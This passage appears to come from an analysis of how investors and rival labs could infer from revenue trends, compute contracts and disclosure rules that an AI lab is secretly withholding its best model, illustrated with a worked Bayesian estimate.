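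The high cost of AI development would not expose a lab that operates openly but keeps its best model secret. Investors and suppliers would see a large, growing lab, but they could not tell from its spending that its best model wasn't for sale. Outsiders would have to learn that from the staff or from the model's effects. For example, rivals might notice that the lab was improving its products unusually quickly.

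If the lab stops releasing new models, outsiders have more evidence. Customers would gradually leave for better products. If quarterly revenue fell by 10% each quarter, it would be about $11.2 billion after a year, and the lab would have lost $15.4 billion of sales compared with keeping revenue flat. A lab with $239 billion could afford this. It would have to report the lower revenue and discuss the trend, and its managers couldn't blame weak demand for AI if they knew their own decision was the cause. They could refuse to comment on unreleased models, but if they had always discussed the next one freely, investors would notice the change.

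Outsiders would still struggle to tell a secret success from a failure. A lab may also stop releasing models because a training run went wrong or because it has safety concerns. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the lab is hiding a breakthrough. It also thinks that a lab with a breakthrough would stop its releases 80% of the time, and a lab without one 20% of the time. When the releases stop, the rival's estimate should rise to:

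> (5% × 80%) ÷ (5% × 80% + 95% × 20%) = 17%

A year later, sales have fallen, but the lab is signing new contracts for more compute. The rival might think 70% of labs with a secret breakthrough would do this, and only 10% of the others. That would raise its estimate of the chance that this lab has a breakthrough from 17% to about 60%. These percentages are guesses, but they show which financial evidence would be most useful. The rival should count only new contracts, because a failing lab also has to keep paying for compute it ordered years ago.

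Founder control would help the managers continue despite a falling share price, but it wouldn't help them raise more money. When the cash ran low, new investors would want to know why a lab with falling sales needed more chips, and the managers would have to show some of them the secret model or accept a very low price for new shares. They could keep the model secret for a couple of years on money they had already raised, but probably not indefinitely, unless the model had started earning money in some other way.

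A government could provide the missing money. If it paid the lab for the model and classified the details, SEC rules would keep those details out of the lab's filings. But the 10% rule on large customers would still apply, so government payments above about $6.8 billion a year would normally appear in this lab's accounts. A rival that saw such payments begin just as the lab stopped releasing models would have good reason to suspect that the lab was now selling its best model only to the government.
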